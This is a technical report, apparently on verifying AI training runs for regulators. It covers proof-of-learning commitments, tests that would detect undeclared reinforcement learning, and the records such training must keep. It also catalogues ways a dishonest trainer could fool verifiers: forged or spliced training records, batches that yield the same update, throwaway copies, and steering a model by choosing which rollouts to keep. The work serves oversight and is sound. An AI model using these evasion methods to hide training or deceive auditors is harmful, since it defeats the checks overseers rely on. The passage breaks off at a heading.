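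Changing one bit of one example changes the seed, and therefore the initial weights and the entire order of the examples. A verifier who has only the hashes of the examples can recompute the seed and compare $W_0$ with the first checkpoint. This exact comparison replaces the looser statistical test in the original proof-of-learning protocol. To check the order, the verifier uses the memorization test, which can identify the segment in which the model trained on an example, but not the step. The prover has to save at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with only one, every segment would contain the whole dataset and any order would pass.

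The certified order stops a prover from designing data around known weights. A prover who knows the weights $\theta_i$ can construct a batch whose gradient pushes them in a chosen direction, for example towards a model trained in secret. But under this protocol the seed depends on every example, including those in the new batch, and the initial weights and all earlier batches depend on the seed. Inserting the new batch therefore changes the initial weights and the data order, so the run no longer reaches the $\theta_i$ that the batch was designed for.

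Choi and colleagues acknowledge that examples that pushed almost any weights in the same direction would still have their effect after the reshuffling, although they knew of no way to make such examples. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest looking for them by checking whether most gradients in a sample are unusually similar. The security argument also depends on treating the hash as a perfectly random function, which no real hash function is.

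The prover can still try many seeds and keep the one it prefers. The 32 bits of $s_{rand}$ allow about 4.3 billion seeds, and trivial edits to the data give more options. Choi and colleagues argue informally that the prover can't use this to steer a large network to a chosen set of final weights. Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes, and a layer of $b$ units has $b!$ such orderings. Random initial weights are equally likely to lead to any of them, so reaching a particular one would take an enormous number of tries. The argument assumes that the equivalent solutions lie far apart, which isn't true of every network, and it doesn't carry over to fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same weights.

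*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) describes a blockchain protocol that prevents the prover from choosing the seed by deriving it from a hash of the previous block and the prover's identity. The dataset comes with the assigned task, so the seed doesn't need to depend on the dataset. A regulator could combine the two designs by deriving the seed from a hash of the dataset commitment and a public random number that is released only after the prover commits.

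### Turning the limit into a test

Shavit proposed a similar precaution, in which the prover commits to its hyperparameters and training batches at the start of the run. The chip's firmware would log the hash to show that the commitment came before any later snapshot of the weights. He added that it is "not obvious how to extend this approach" to online reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues exclude both reinforcement learning and the joint training of several models, where the data is also unknown in advance. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed a random data order as inapplicable to data that a model generates during training. They suggest that a verifier could instead examine how the prover generated the data, for example by asking for the program that produced it, but warn that a prover could also generate synthetic data maliciously.

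For a regulator who wants to exclude reinforcement learning, this limit is useful. On-policy training can't commit to all its data in advance, so a run that did so was not on-policy. The argument has three premises:

- *Data:* the prover fixed all the training data before the initial weights existed.
- *Code:* the training code never samples from the model, and its only inputs are the committed data, settings and seed.
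- *Coverage:* the record includes every update between the initial weights and the final ones.

It follows that no training example depended on this run's weights. The initial weights came after the data, and each later set of weights is a function of the previous set and the data. The verifier doesn't have to judge who wrote a text or whether it looks like a model's output. Breaking a premise doesn't show that a run used reinforcement learning, since many runs that don't use it also break one.

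The certified seed can establish the data premise without a trusted clock, because nobody can compute $W_0$ until the dataset is final.

To establish the code premise, the verifier has to read the training program or confine it. Baker and colleagues describe a way to confine it. The prover splits its code into a forward pass with a loss function, a backward pass that computes the gradient, and an update rule that adds a simple function of the gradients to the weights. During a replay, the verifier's own program connects these parts and runs each in a sandbox. This leaves the prover little room to cheat outside the forward pass and the loss function. But both receive the weights, so they could generate text from the model and train on it, and someone still has to inspect them. The structure alone doesn't rule out reinforcement learning either. Baker and colleagues note that it accommodates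 the optimizers used in PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Coverage is the hardest premise to establish. Replaying a few segments can miss undeclared updates, and Choi and colleagues say that their method also can't detect small modifications to the weights. Liu and Sharma's signed chain of records would establish coverage if the verifier could trust the recording program. The verifier must also confirm that the model in use matches the final checkpoint, because the prover could add a short stage of reinforcement learning after it. The argument doesn't apply to models trained outside the committed run.

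### When an existing model wrote the data

Suppose a company has a finished model write solutions to 10,000 mathematics problems and keeps the correct ones. It commits to this dataset and then trains the same model on it. The dataset was complete before the first update, the training code generates no samples, and a replay reproduces every step. Yet the model has learned from its own rewarded answers, which is the raw-reward form of the policy gradient. The company does not meet the data premise because the initial weights are older than the data. It would meet the premise if the only requirement were that the data existed before training started.

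*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives an example of a commitment for fine-tuning. For each run, the prover publishes a commitment to the dataset, a digest of the starting weights and a public seed that lets outsiders check the sampling. These values identify the data and the starting model, but they don't show which came first. The prover could also chain runs, starting each from the previous run's final weights. Ten such runs would amount to ten rounds of reinforcement learning, each with a valid commitment.

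Shavit anticipated that a prover might report one long run as several short ones. To prevent this, he proposes requiring every run to start from pseudorandom weights that the verifier can recompute from a short seed. Taken literally, this rule would forbid fine-tuning as a separate run. A developer could treat pretraining and fine-tuning as one run and commit to the data for both before pretraining starts, but it would then have to write its fine-tuning examples without seeing what the pretrained model does badly.

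A run also passes the test if an older model wrote the data and a new model starts from random weights. This result is correct, because the new model's weights had no influence on the data. But the older model may have gone through any amount of reinforcement learning, and the new one learns to imitate it. A regulator worried about what reinforcement learning teaches a model to do will also need the older model's training history.

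### Preference training and rewards

In offline preference training, the dataset contains pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. The most common method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_c$ relative to the rejected answer $y_r$. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the loss as

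$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is a constant and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, usually the starting model. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

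In DPO, the answers stay the same throughout training, and only their coefficient depends on the current weights. If people or another model wrote the answers, and the prover also commits to the reference model, DPO can satisfy all three premises. A regulator may still want to count it as reinforcement learning, since it derives from the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The regulator would then need a rule about the loss function, because DPO has the same data timing as supervised learning.

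The prover has to commit to each example's reward, or a fixed rule for computing it, as well as its text. A program can still score fixed answers during the run if the prover has committed to the program and its scores depend only on the answers, because it could have computed the same scores beforehand. The code premise fails if the scores come from outside, for example from staff who watch the model's progress and adjust the rewards. Although the texts would still be independent of this run's weights, what the model learns from them would depend on those weights.

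Even this leaves an exception. Take a multiple-choice question with four possible answers, of which B is correct. The prover commits to all four answers, with a reward of 1 for B and 0 for the others. During training, the code computes the current probability of each answer and multiplies it by the answer's advantage:

| Answer | Current probability | Reward | Advantage | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
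| A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.21 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.06 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

The advantage is the reward minus the expected reward of 0.3. With these coefficients, the update is the exact policy gradient. Ordinary reinforcement learning samples answers only because it can't average over all of them, but here there are only four, so it can. All three premises hold and no example depended on the weights, yet the model has undergone on-policy reinforcement learning. Long answers are far too numerous to list, but a prover could approximate this update by committing to a large pool of candidates and weighting each one by its current probability. The verifier therefore has to read the formula for the coefficients even when it trusts the commitment.

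### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the ordinary version, the teacher writes the texts, so the prover can commit to them in advance. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer, the teacher gives probabilities for each token of that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's current weights determine the texts, so the run violates both the data and code premises. The method doesn't need a task reward, and the developer might reasonably call it supervised learning.

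The test detects whether a model's own output feeds back into its training, so it would clear a student that copies a teacher heavily trained by reinforcement learning, but not a student whose teacher merely corrects its drafts. Limiting this feedback may be right if the concern is a model that improves through its own trial and error, but it matches poorly with a cap on "reinforcement learning" as developers use the term.

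### What a full commitment would forbid

A commitment to all the data would also rule out many changes that developers ordinarily make during training. If a model does badly on programming evaluations partway through, they may add more code to the mix. They may skip batches after a sudden rise in the loss, or remove documents that turn out to contain test questions. In a run lasting months, they may want to add recent text. If the commitment covers hyperparameters too, as Shavit suggests, developers couldn't lower the learning rate when training becomes unstable, unless they had committed to a rule for doing so.

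Planned changes are easier to handle. Choi and colleagues let the generator of the data order repeat data over several epochs or follow a randomized curriculum, which changes the mix of data over time. Baker and colleagues consider a random order only partly feasible when the curriculum requires a fixed order.

A prover allowed to delete data during the run could use deletion to imitate fresh samples from the current model, even though deletion adds no new text. Suppose the prover has committed to many answers from an older model. It could keep each answer with a probability proportional to how much likelier the current model is to write it than the older model was. This is a standard statistical technique called rejection sampling, and the surviving answers would be distributed as if the current model had written them. To be safe, an exception that allows deletion would need a reason unrelated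 to the model's current behaviour, such as a court order.

### Committing in portions

Choi and colleagues offer a more flexible variant for what they call the *batch-online* setting, where the prover receives a series of datasets and trains on each before seeing the next. The prover computes a new seed from each dataset and uses it to shuffle that dataset. Between datasets, it can change the mix, drop bad documents or add new ones, including text that the model has just written.

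Consider a run of 1,000 updates, with 64 examples per update, in ten portions. Each portion contains 6,400 examples and lasts 100 updates. The run proceeds as follows:

1. The prover commits to portion 1, computes the initial weights $\theta_0$ and the order from its hash, and trains up to $\theta_{100}$.
2. It may now sample from $\theta_{100}$ and put the results in portion 2. It commits to that portion, computes the new order and trains up to $\theta_{200}$.
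3. It repeats this until portion 10, which can contain text written by $\theta_{900}$ but by no later weights of the run.

The model's output can therefore enter the training data at nine points. On-policy training with a fresh batch for every update would have 999 such points. In general, a run of $N$ updates split into portions of $m$ updates has $N/m - 1$ of them, or $N/m$ if it starts from an already trained model that can write the first portion too. Within a portion, the text becomes more outdated with each update. Update 101 trains $\theta_{100}$ on its own text, but update 200 trains $\theta_{199}$ on text that $\theta_{100}$ wrote 99 updates earlier.

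The prover can't add newer text halfway through a portion. Adding an answer from $\theta_{150}$ to portion 2 would change the portion's hash, and therefore the order of the examples in the 50 updates already made. But the prover could train a throwaway copy for 50 updates, sample from it, and restart the portion with the new text. The throwaway copy would not be part of the committed run, but in fine-tuning it might be almost the same as the committed model. Detecting this requires accounting for computation the prover did outside the record.

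Small portions also weaken the certified order. Choi and colleagues require each portion to be large enough that the prover can't try seeds until it gets the order it wants. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, while a hundred have about $10^{158}$. If a portion shrinks to a single batch, as in fully on-policy training, the order has no effect because the update averages over the batch. Even with large portions, the prover knows the current weights when it chooses the next portion. If the weights change little over 100 updates, as they may in fine-tuning, data designed for $\theta_{100}$ could still have much of its intended effect at $\theta_{150}$.

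Lanchantin and colleagues ran an experiment that roughly tests how much ten portions would restrain reinforcement learning in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, with DPO on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote its own candidate answers, and the experimenters varied how often they updated the copy that wrote them. The table shows the percentage of test problems each version solved.

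| Copy that wrote the answers | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| Starting model throughout | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| Updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| Updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| Updated at every step | 58.7 | 39.6 |

Updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step. The differences between the last three rows are within noise, with standard errors of 1.1 to 1.2 points on Math500. A cap of one feedback point per 100 updates would therefore have caused this developer no measurable loss in accuracy. Even the single round, with answers from the starting model only, gained 6.3 points on Math500, compared with 11.3 for fully online training.

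Instruction-following needed more frequent updates than mathematics did, and Lanchantin and colleagues found training with updates every 100 steps too unstable under their settings. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, the win rate was 53% for offline training, 82% with updates every 10 steps and 83% with updates at every step. These experiments all started from one fairly small model, so the portion size that would hold back a frontier model may be different. For the mathematics task, portions would have to be much longer than 100 updates to make any difference, and a developer starting from a trained model would still get more than half the benefit from a single portion.

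## Forged training records and data chosen by the trainer

A prover that picks its data during the run can pick data that misleads the verifier. Researchers have mostly studied this danger in ordinary training. They call a false transcript that passes the verifier's checks a *spoof*. The table lists the main kinds of spoof and the defences against them, which come largely from Choi and colleagues.

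| Spoof | Weakness it exploits | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient starting weights, close to the finished model | Statistical tests for random weights are loose | Compute the starting weights from a hash of the data |
| Synthetic or reordered data that pushes the weights in a chosen direction | Replay accepts any batch that gives the recorded update | Fix the data order with the same hash |
| Two runs joined together and presented as one | The verifier re-runs only a few segments | Re-run the largest weight changes, and test whether the model remembers earlier data |
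| Invented checkpoints, interpolated between real ones | Very small steps can hide inside a fixed tolerance | Scale the tolerance to the size of the step, and run the memorization test |
| Undeclared data added, or declared data left out | The verifier has no copy of undeclared data | Re-run segments to find additions, and use the memorization test to find omissions |

### Designed data and invented checkpoints

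Steering a model with specially designed data is difficult if the model starts from random weights. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) compare the size of the data with the size of the update. A photograph in the CIFAR-10 dataset is 3,072 whole numbers from 0 to 255, while a gradient of the image classifier ResNet-20 has about 270,000 components. Altering one photograph can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible updates.

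They also tested whether training on any single example would move a model closer to a trained target model that had a different random start. No example did, either at the start or after 200 epochs. This is good evidence that a forger can't reach a stolen model from an unrelated start. But reinforcement learning usually starts from an existing model, so a declared run and a hidden one could begin at the same weights and end close together. The experiments don't cover that case.

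Invented checkpoints can pass if the tolerance is a fixed distance, because very short steps fall within it whatever their direction. Like Choi and colleagues, Fang and colleagues scale the tolerance to the update:

$$\lVert g - g' \rVert < \alpha \min\big(\lVert g \rVert, \lVert g' \rVert\big)$$

Here $g$ is the recorded update and $g'$ is the one the verifier gets by re-running the segment. This rule also keeps the angle between the two updates below 60° when $\alpha = 1$ and below about 6° when $\alpha = 0.1$. In their experiments, $\alpha = 1$ stopped every attack known at the time, including their own.

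### Added data

In the experiments most relevant to hidden reinforcement learning, Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to a GPT-2 run. Re-running the training detected the additions, but the memorization test missed them. They altered one of the run's 18 segments at a time (the first, the tenth or the last) and repeated each test with four random seeds. The smallest addition they tested, 5% computer code, was still about 25 million tokens, or 50 training steps' worth.

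A large weight change showed which segment to re-run, but a prover could try to hide that sign by leaving out as much declared data as it adds. The memorization test may then detect the omission. The prover could also secretly lower the learning rate for a while, though Choi and colleagues leave open whether this would work without harming the model. If the sign is absent, the verifier has to pick segments at random. Re-running two of the 18 segments would have an 11% chance of finding an altered one if only one was altered, and a 76% chance if nine were.

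### OVIG's comparison of four checks

A prover can also declare its data truthfully but tamper with the update. *OVIG* tests its gradient check against such an attack on Qwen3-4B, using 100 texts chosen because the model only narrowly preferred the correct token to its second choice. It compares four checks by the largest push towards the second choice that each would accept. The table gives the results, and the last two checks use a checkpoint at every step.

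| Check | Largest push accepted (full strength = 1) | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization of recent data | about 1 | 86% |
| Similarity of behaviour to six honest copies of the run | about 0.1 | 64% |
| Distance between weights | about 0.0001 | 0% |
| Gradient percentiles (*OVIG*) | about 0.000001 | 0% |

The distance check did well here only because the checkpoints were close together, and it failed at longer intervals and on ResNet. Each earlier method therefore failed in at least one setting, while OVIG's check blocked the attack in all of them.

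These results probably show the weaknesses of the older checks better than they rank complete systems. The OVIG paper modelled each rival protocol as a limit on the size of the push, without rebuilding it in full, and targeted answers that were easy to change. Still, this kind of tampering would be hard to notice in ordinary evaluations. In a separate test on ResNet, the attack changed all ten targeted answers, but overall accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

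In reinforcement learning, a provider that can choose the rollouts or their rewards can steer the model through the data and may not need to tamper with the update. The declared update is then the real one, so comparing gradients or weights will not reveal the manipulation. The OVIG paper does not test this attack.

### Why nobody can prove these checks secure

Fang and colleagues argue that a proof of security for proof-of-learning would require a better theory of how neural networks train.

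One gap concerns numerical noise. For any checkpoint, there is provably a smallest tolerance that accepts honest updates at a chosen rate, such as 99%. For a particular forger, there is also a largest tolerance that keeps the acceptance rate for false updates below a chosen limit, such as 1%. If the first tolerance is larger than the second, no setting does both. Calculating either one requires knowing how the noise is distributed at that checkpoint, which depends on the weights, the chips and the software. Nobody has an adequate model of that distribution.

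Another gap is in how the verifier chooses which updates to check. Checking a few is as good as checking all only if the few always include a false update when the record contains one. Fang and colleagues call such a set *representative* and say nobody knows how to find one smaller than the whole record. Choosing the largest updates doesn't guarantee a representative set, because the verifier measures each update in isolation.

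Random checks offer a provable guarantee, but it is of little use against a single false update, which may be all a prover needs to join two runs. If one of 78,000 updates is false, 100 random checks would find it about 0.13% of the time.

The last open question is whether someone who already has the final weights can construct a valid record with less computation than honest training requires. If a loss function has only one minimum, everyone who trains for long enough reaches it. But a neural network's loss has many minima, and nobody knows whether having the location of one provides a shortcut to a valid path. Fang and colleagues tried to find such a shortcut and failed, which is weak evidence that none exists.

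This argument mostly concerns checks that allow for noise and sample a few updates. An exact replay of every step, or a cryptographic proof of each one, would avoid the first two gaps. The third gap matters mainly in ownership disputes, since a regulator has to guard against forgeries that take a lot of computation as well as those that take little. Fang and colleagues recommend relying more on commitments, which at least force a forger to produce all its data before learning which steps the verifier will check.

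### When two batches give the same update

Different data can produce nearly the same update, a more basic problem that commitments don't solve. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) call this *forgeability* in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They were studying machine unlearning, in which a developer removes the influence of someone's data from a trained model. If the developer can replace every batch containing that data with one that gives almost the same update, it can produce a record of the same model being trained without the data.

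This is possible because the update depends on the average gradient of a batch. For a model with a single weight, two examples with gradients of 1 and 5 average 3, and so do two examples with gradients of 2 and 4. Replaying the update doesn't reveal which batch was used. In a real model, millions of components have to match, so an exact match is much less likely, but the verifier tolerates some noise and therefore also accepts near matches. Large batches make near matches easier to find, because averages over many examples from the same source tend towards the same value. Thudi and colleagues got the error below $10^{-4}$ in their experiments and warned of an arms race between forgers and verifiers.

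Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) used the idea in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* to contest claims that a model had trained on a particular example. They constructed what they call a *proof of repudiation*, a training record that omits the example but leads to almost the same model. They counted a proof as valid if the two models' weights were close and standard tests for training data gave the same result on both. They produced valid proofs for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10.

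It doesn't work for examples that are unlike the rest of the data. Kong and colleagues prove this for logistic regression, a simple model whose gradient on an example $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\big(\text{sigmoid}(w^\top x) - y\big)\, x$$

The gradient always points along $x$ or directly away from it. If $x$ has a component that no other example has, no combination of the other examples' gradients can reproduce its gradient. For the same reason, an unusual rollout might be hard to replace and a routine one easy.

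The threat from forging depends on the verifier's tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how much honest repetitions of the same training step differ on tabular data, images and text. The errors from existing forging methods were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a verifier that sets its tolerance by the actual noise would reject those forgeries. For the networks they analysed, there may be infinitely many exact forgeries, which are batches with exactly the same gradient, but almost all contain impossible values, such as a pixel brighter than the maximum. They conjecture that finding a usable one is computationally infeasible, even for logistic regression.

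*The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) comes to a similar conclusion by calculating how much of the space of possible data can imitate a given gradient to within a tolerance $\epsilon$. Under mild assumptions, this volume shrinks like $\epsilon^{(d-r)/2}$ as $\epsilon$ gets smaller, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the data and $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If $d - r$ is 100, making the tolerance ten times stricter shrinks the volume by a factor of $10^{50}$. A random data point will therefore almost never work as a forgery. This is only partly reassuring, because forgers search for good candidates instead of guessing.

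Unless the tolerance is close to the real noise, a successful replay therefore doesn't support a developer's claim that it did not use an example. Liu and Sharma avoid needing a tolerance by replaying updates exactly on the trainer's own machine. But the verifier has to supply a text to check that their record leaves it out, so it can't check for rollouts it has never seen.

Under a cap on reinforcement learning, the main worry is a forged training record that replaces a batch of rollouts with human demonstrations that give the same update. None of these works tested this forgery. Reinforcement learning might make it easier because every example carries a weight. A prover that can set the weights freely can mix the same examples in any proportions, which allows many more updates than a plain average. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the weights to be computed from recorded rewards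 using a fixed rule.

### When the trainer knows the weights first

The certified data order cannot be used in reinforcement learning, because the weights exist before the data does. Choi and colleagues leave finding a replacement to future work.

The prover doesn't need to invent any data to take advantage of this. It can steer the model simply by choosing which genuine rollouts to keep. Suppose a model writes 40 answers to a question, either by running code or by reasoning in prose, and the two methods are equally reliable:

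| | Right (reward 1) | Wrong (reward 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons in prose | 18 | 18 |

If the trainer uses all 40 answers with GRPO, right answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. The advantages cancel out within each method, so the update doesn't favour either method. If the trainer instead keeps only the two right answers that used code and two of the wrong answers in prose, the advantages are still +1 and −1. But the code answers now have all the positive advantages and the prose answers have all the negative ones, so the update makes the model more likely to run code.

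All four rollouts in the transcript are genuine samples from the current model, their rewards are correct, and the update replays perfectly. Yet the trainer has in effect rewarded the use of code, although the scoring program contains no rule about it. The example is constructed, and no published experiment seems to measure how far a trainer could steer a model this way.

### Why developers discard rollouts

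Banning discards would be simple, but developers have good reasons to discard some answers. For example, they remove groups of answers with identical rewards, which have zero advantage and so teach the model nothing. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts generated on outside contributors' computers. Each round of training used 16 answers to each of 256 questions, and the system kept sampling until it had a full batch of answers with non-zero advantages.

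This can lead to many discards. If the model has a 95% chance of answering a question correctly, all 16 answers will be right 44% of the time. With only such questions, the system would need about 457 groups to fill a batch of 256. (INTELLECT-2 also used a small reward for answer length, which this calculation ignores.)

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes even more selective training. Its network pays outside participants, called miners, to generate rollouts for a central trainer. In each six-minute window, the miners generate three to four times as many rollouts as the trainer can use. The trainer removes groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward and ranks the rest by a score that combines reward per token with the spread of advantages in the group. It then trains only on the top fraction.

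This is a reasonable way to make training efficient, and anyone with the full set of rollouts could check whether the trainer followed the rule. A verifier without the full set has little idea how the trainer chose the groups. There are about $10^{96}$ ways to choose 100 groups out of 400, and each would produce a transcript of genuine samples.

### Taking the choices away from the trainer

To prevent this kind of steering, a protocol has to fix four things that a trainer can normally choose:

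| Choice | How the trainer could misuse it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Pick questions whose answers push the model in the desired direction | Commit to a list of prompts and let the verifier's random number select from it |
| Random seeds | Sample again until a suitable answer appears | Derive every seed from the verifier's random number |
| Discarded rollouts | Keep only the convenient ones | Log every rollout and commit to the filtering rule |
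| Rewards | Misreport scores or change how they work | Commit to the scoring program and recompute a sample of the scores |

These safeguards depend on one another. Before the run, the prover would commit to the prompt list, the scoring program and the filtering rule. Each training step could then work like this:

1. The prover commits to the current weights.
2. The verifier releases a new random number, which could also come from a public source that neither side controls.
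3. The prover hashes this number with the step number and a position in the batch. The result determines the prompt and the random seed for the rollout at that position.
4. The prover generates a rollout for every position, commits to all of them and their rewards, and only then applies the filter and updates the weights.

If a step requires 4,096 rollouts, the log must have 4,096 numbered entries, so the prover can't silently drop number 17. If the filter requires more samples, the prover continues with number 4,097. The prover must also commit to the rule for when to stop, or it could stop whenever it suited the prover.

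The prover has to commit to its weights before it learns the random number. Otherwise it could make small changes to the weights until they produced rollouts it liked. A prover that disliked its rollouts might also go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again. To expose such retries, the commitments should go into a log that nobody can edit, with only one entry allowed for each step.

Forging research supports taking random choices away from the trainer. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a design for proving in zero knowledge that a model has unlearned some data, describes two published forging methods, one of which it calls "Adversary-Controlled Random Sampling", and proposes a defence against each. In the versions of this method that Suliman and colleagues describe, the forger draws many candidate batches and keeps the one with the closest gradient. The forger could not do this if they had to accept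 the first draw.

### The data checks in INTELLECT-2 and grail

Both systems already use some of these safeguards. Jaghouar and colleagues wanted to stop contributors from picking easy questions, so each contributor's computer selects its questions with a fixed seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{number of submissions for this step}$$

Validators repeat the selection and reject work on any other questions. Because the formula uses no fresh randomness from a verifier, a contributor could work out its questions for later steps in advance, and one that could register many addresses might look for an address with convenient questions. The seed also determines only the choice of questions, so a contributor could still write several answers to the assigned question and submit the one it preferred.

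Templar Research's payment rule discourages miners from using multiple identities. A miner's score rises with the fourth power of its share of the rollouts, so splitting the work equally between two identities would cut the combined score to an eighth. This deters people who want to earn money, but a government that wanted to hide a training run wouldn't care about the lost payment.

The grail validators recompute the rewards of the rollouts they sample and check that each one uses the assigned prompt. The data checks in *INTELLECT-2* require reported rewards and advantages to fall within set limits, so a false reward of 1 in place of a 0 would pass them.

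In INTELLECT-2, a small detail of the prompt could also affect the reward. Each prompt asked the model to think for a given number of tokens, and the reward fell by 0.0003 for every token above or below that target. An answer of 3,000 tokens would lose 0.3 if the target was 2,000 but 0.9 if it was 6,000. A trainer who could choose the target after seeing the answer would have considerable control over the reward, so the verifier's random number should determine the target as well.

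Both systems were designed to check the outsiders who generate rollouts, while the central trainer filters the results and updates the model. A regulator would need to check the trainer instead. The two projects show that assigned prompts and routine checks are practical in a working system, but they provide no evidence about whether such checks would stop a dishonest trainer.

The numbered log also works only if the verifier can confirm that each rollout came from its assigned seed. Otherwise, the prover can generate a hundred answers for position 17 and log only the one it prefers.

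## What the record of a reinforcement-learning step must contain

To replay a step of ordinary training, a verifier needs the starting checkpoint, the batch and the settings. A reinforcement-learning step also depends on the sampler that produces the text, the sampler's settings, any replies from tools, the program or model that scores the result, and possibly two more models that affect how much each token counts. If the record omits any of these, a dishonest prover can later choose whichever version of it best explains the update.

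### What the prover commits to

The prover commits to everything it can before the run starts, and to the rest as soon as it exists.

| Object | Commitment | When |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights and optimizer state | Merkle root | Before each step |
| Prompts | Merkle root of the full list, plus the rule for drawing from it | Before the run |
| Sampler settings and seeds | Hash of the settings and software version, plus the rule that turns the verifier's random number into seeds | Before the run |
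| Rollouts | Merkle root with one entry per rollout | After sampling, before the update |
| Environment | Hash of the software that the policy interacts with | Before the run |
| Environment replies | Merkle root, together with the rollouts | After sampling, before the update |
| Reward program | Hash of the code, answer key and tests | Before the run |
| Reward model, if there is one | Merkle root of its weights, plus a reference to the record of its own training | Before the run |
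| Critic, if there is one | Merkle root of its weights and optimizer state | Before each step |
| Reference policy, if there is one | Merkle root of its weights | Before the run |
| Update rule | Hash of the code for filtering, advantages, clipping and averaging | Before the run |
| Human labels | Merkle root, with a secret random number mixed into each label | When people give them |

The record must include the sampler settings, which are easy to overlook. The *temperature*, for example, sharpens or flattens the policy's probabilities before the sampler draws a token. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1, the less likely token's probability falls to about 0.06 at temperature 0.5. A verifier who doesn't know the temperature can't judge whether a rollout contains suspiciously many unlikely tokens.

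The record should store rollouts as token IDs, because the same text can correspond to several token sequences. A model might write 77 as one token or as two 7s, with different probabilities, and converting the text back into tokens may not recover the sequence the policy sampled. The validators in Templar Research's grail network therefore check the token IDs directly.

The record also has to mark where each token came from. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for KCoder, a coding agent in production use. Besides working on its task, an agent of this kind condenses old parts of the conversation into summaries, writes notes to a memory and starts sub-agents. In an ordinary log, all of this looks like the policy's own output on the task. Training on such a log biases the gradient, and the error doesn't show in the reward curves. A dishonest prover could introduce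 the same error deliberately by marking text from elsewhere as the policy's own.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO compared

The objects in the record depend on the training algorithm. The table compares three common ones, using Lambert's descriptions.

| Method | How it works | Source of the text | Models needed besides the policy and any reward model | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Compares the reward with a critic's forecast at each token | The policy, during the run | A critic, and usually a reference policy | Yes |
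| GRPO | Compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt | The policy, during the run | Often a reference policy | Yes |
| DPO | Makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one | Usually a fixed dataset | A reference policy | No |

The reference policy is normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO and GRPO can use it to penalize the policy for drifting too far from it. Many recent runs on reasoning tasks leave the penalty out. Jaghouar and colleagues kept a small penalty in INTELLECT-2, while grail has none.

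PPO needs the longest record because it trains a critic, usually another large language model, along with the policy. If an answer earns a reward of 1, the advantage is 0.1 when the critic predicted 0.9, but 0.8 when it predicted 0.2. A prover who could swap critics after seeing the answers could therefore strengthen or weaken the update on any of them without changing the rewards. To prevent this, the prover must make a new commitment to the critic at every step, and the verifier must replay the critic's training too.

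DPO needs the shortest record because it has no intermediate reward model and, with fixed pairs, no sampling to check. Labels in the dataset specify which answer is better, so the record is only as trustworthy as those labels.

### Why the name of the algorithm is not enough

Developers change these algorithms so often that the word "GRPO" in a record doesn't tell a verifier how to compute the update.

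The record must state how the loss is averaged over tokens, because a prover who could pick the rule after seeing the rollouts could favour short answers or long ones. Take a batch of two answers, one with 100 tokens and one with 1,000. Standard GRPO averages within each answer first and then across the two answers, so each token in the short answer gets a weight of 1/200 and each token in the long one gets 1/2,000. INTELLECT-2 and grail average over all the tokens together, which gives every token a weight of 1/1,100.

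Clipping rules vary as well. Suppose a token has become ten times as probable since the policy sampled it, giving it a ratio of 10, and that its advantage is −1. Under standard GRPO, the token enters the update with a coefficient of −10. Jaghouar and colleagues found that such tokens made training unstable, so they capped the ratio at 4 for negative advantages. Above the cap the objective is flat, so the same token has no effect on the update. Grail uses different upper and lower limits, and computes one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token. The prover should therefore commit to the code of the update rule and all its settings.

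Clipping also makes replay more sensitive to small numerical differences between machines. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with a positive advantage contributes fully to the gradient at a ratio of 1.1999 but not at all at 1.2001, so an honest replay may clip a slightly different set of tokens. The prover could record which tokens it clipped. The verifier would then clip the same tokens in the replay and check that, wherever its own calculation disagrees, the ratio is very close to the limit.

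### A blueprint for proving reinforcement-learning steps

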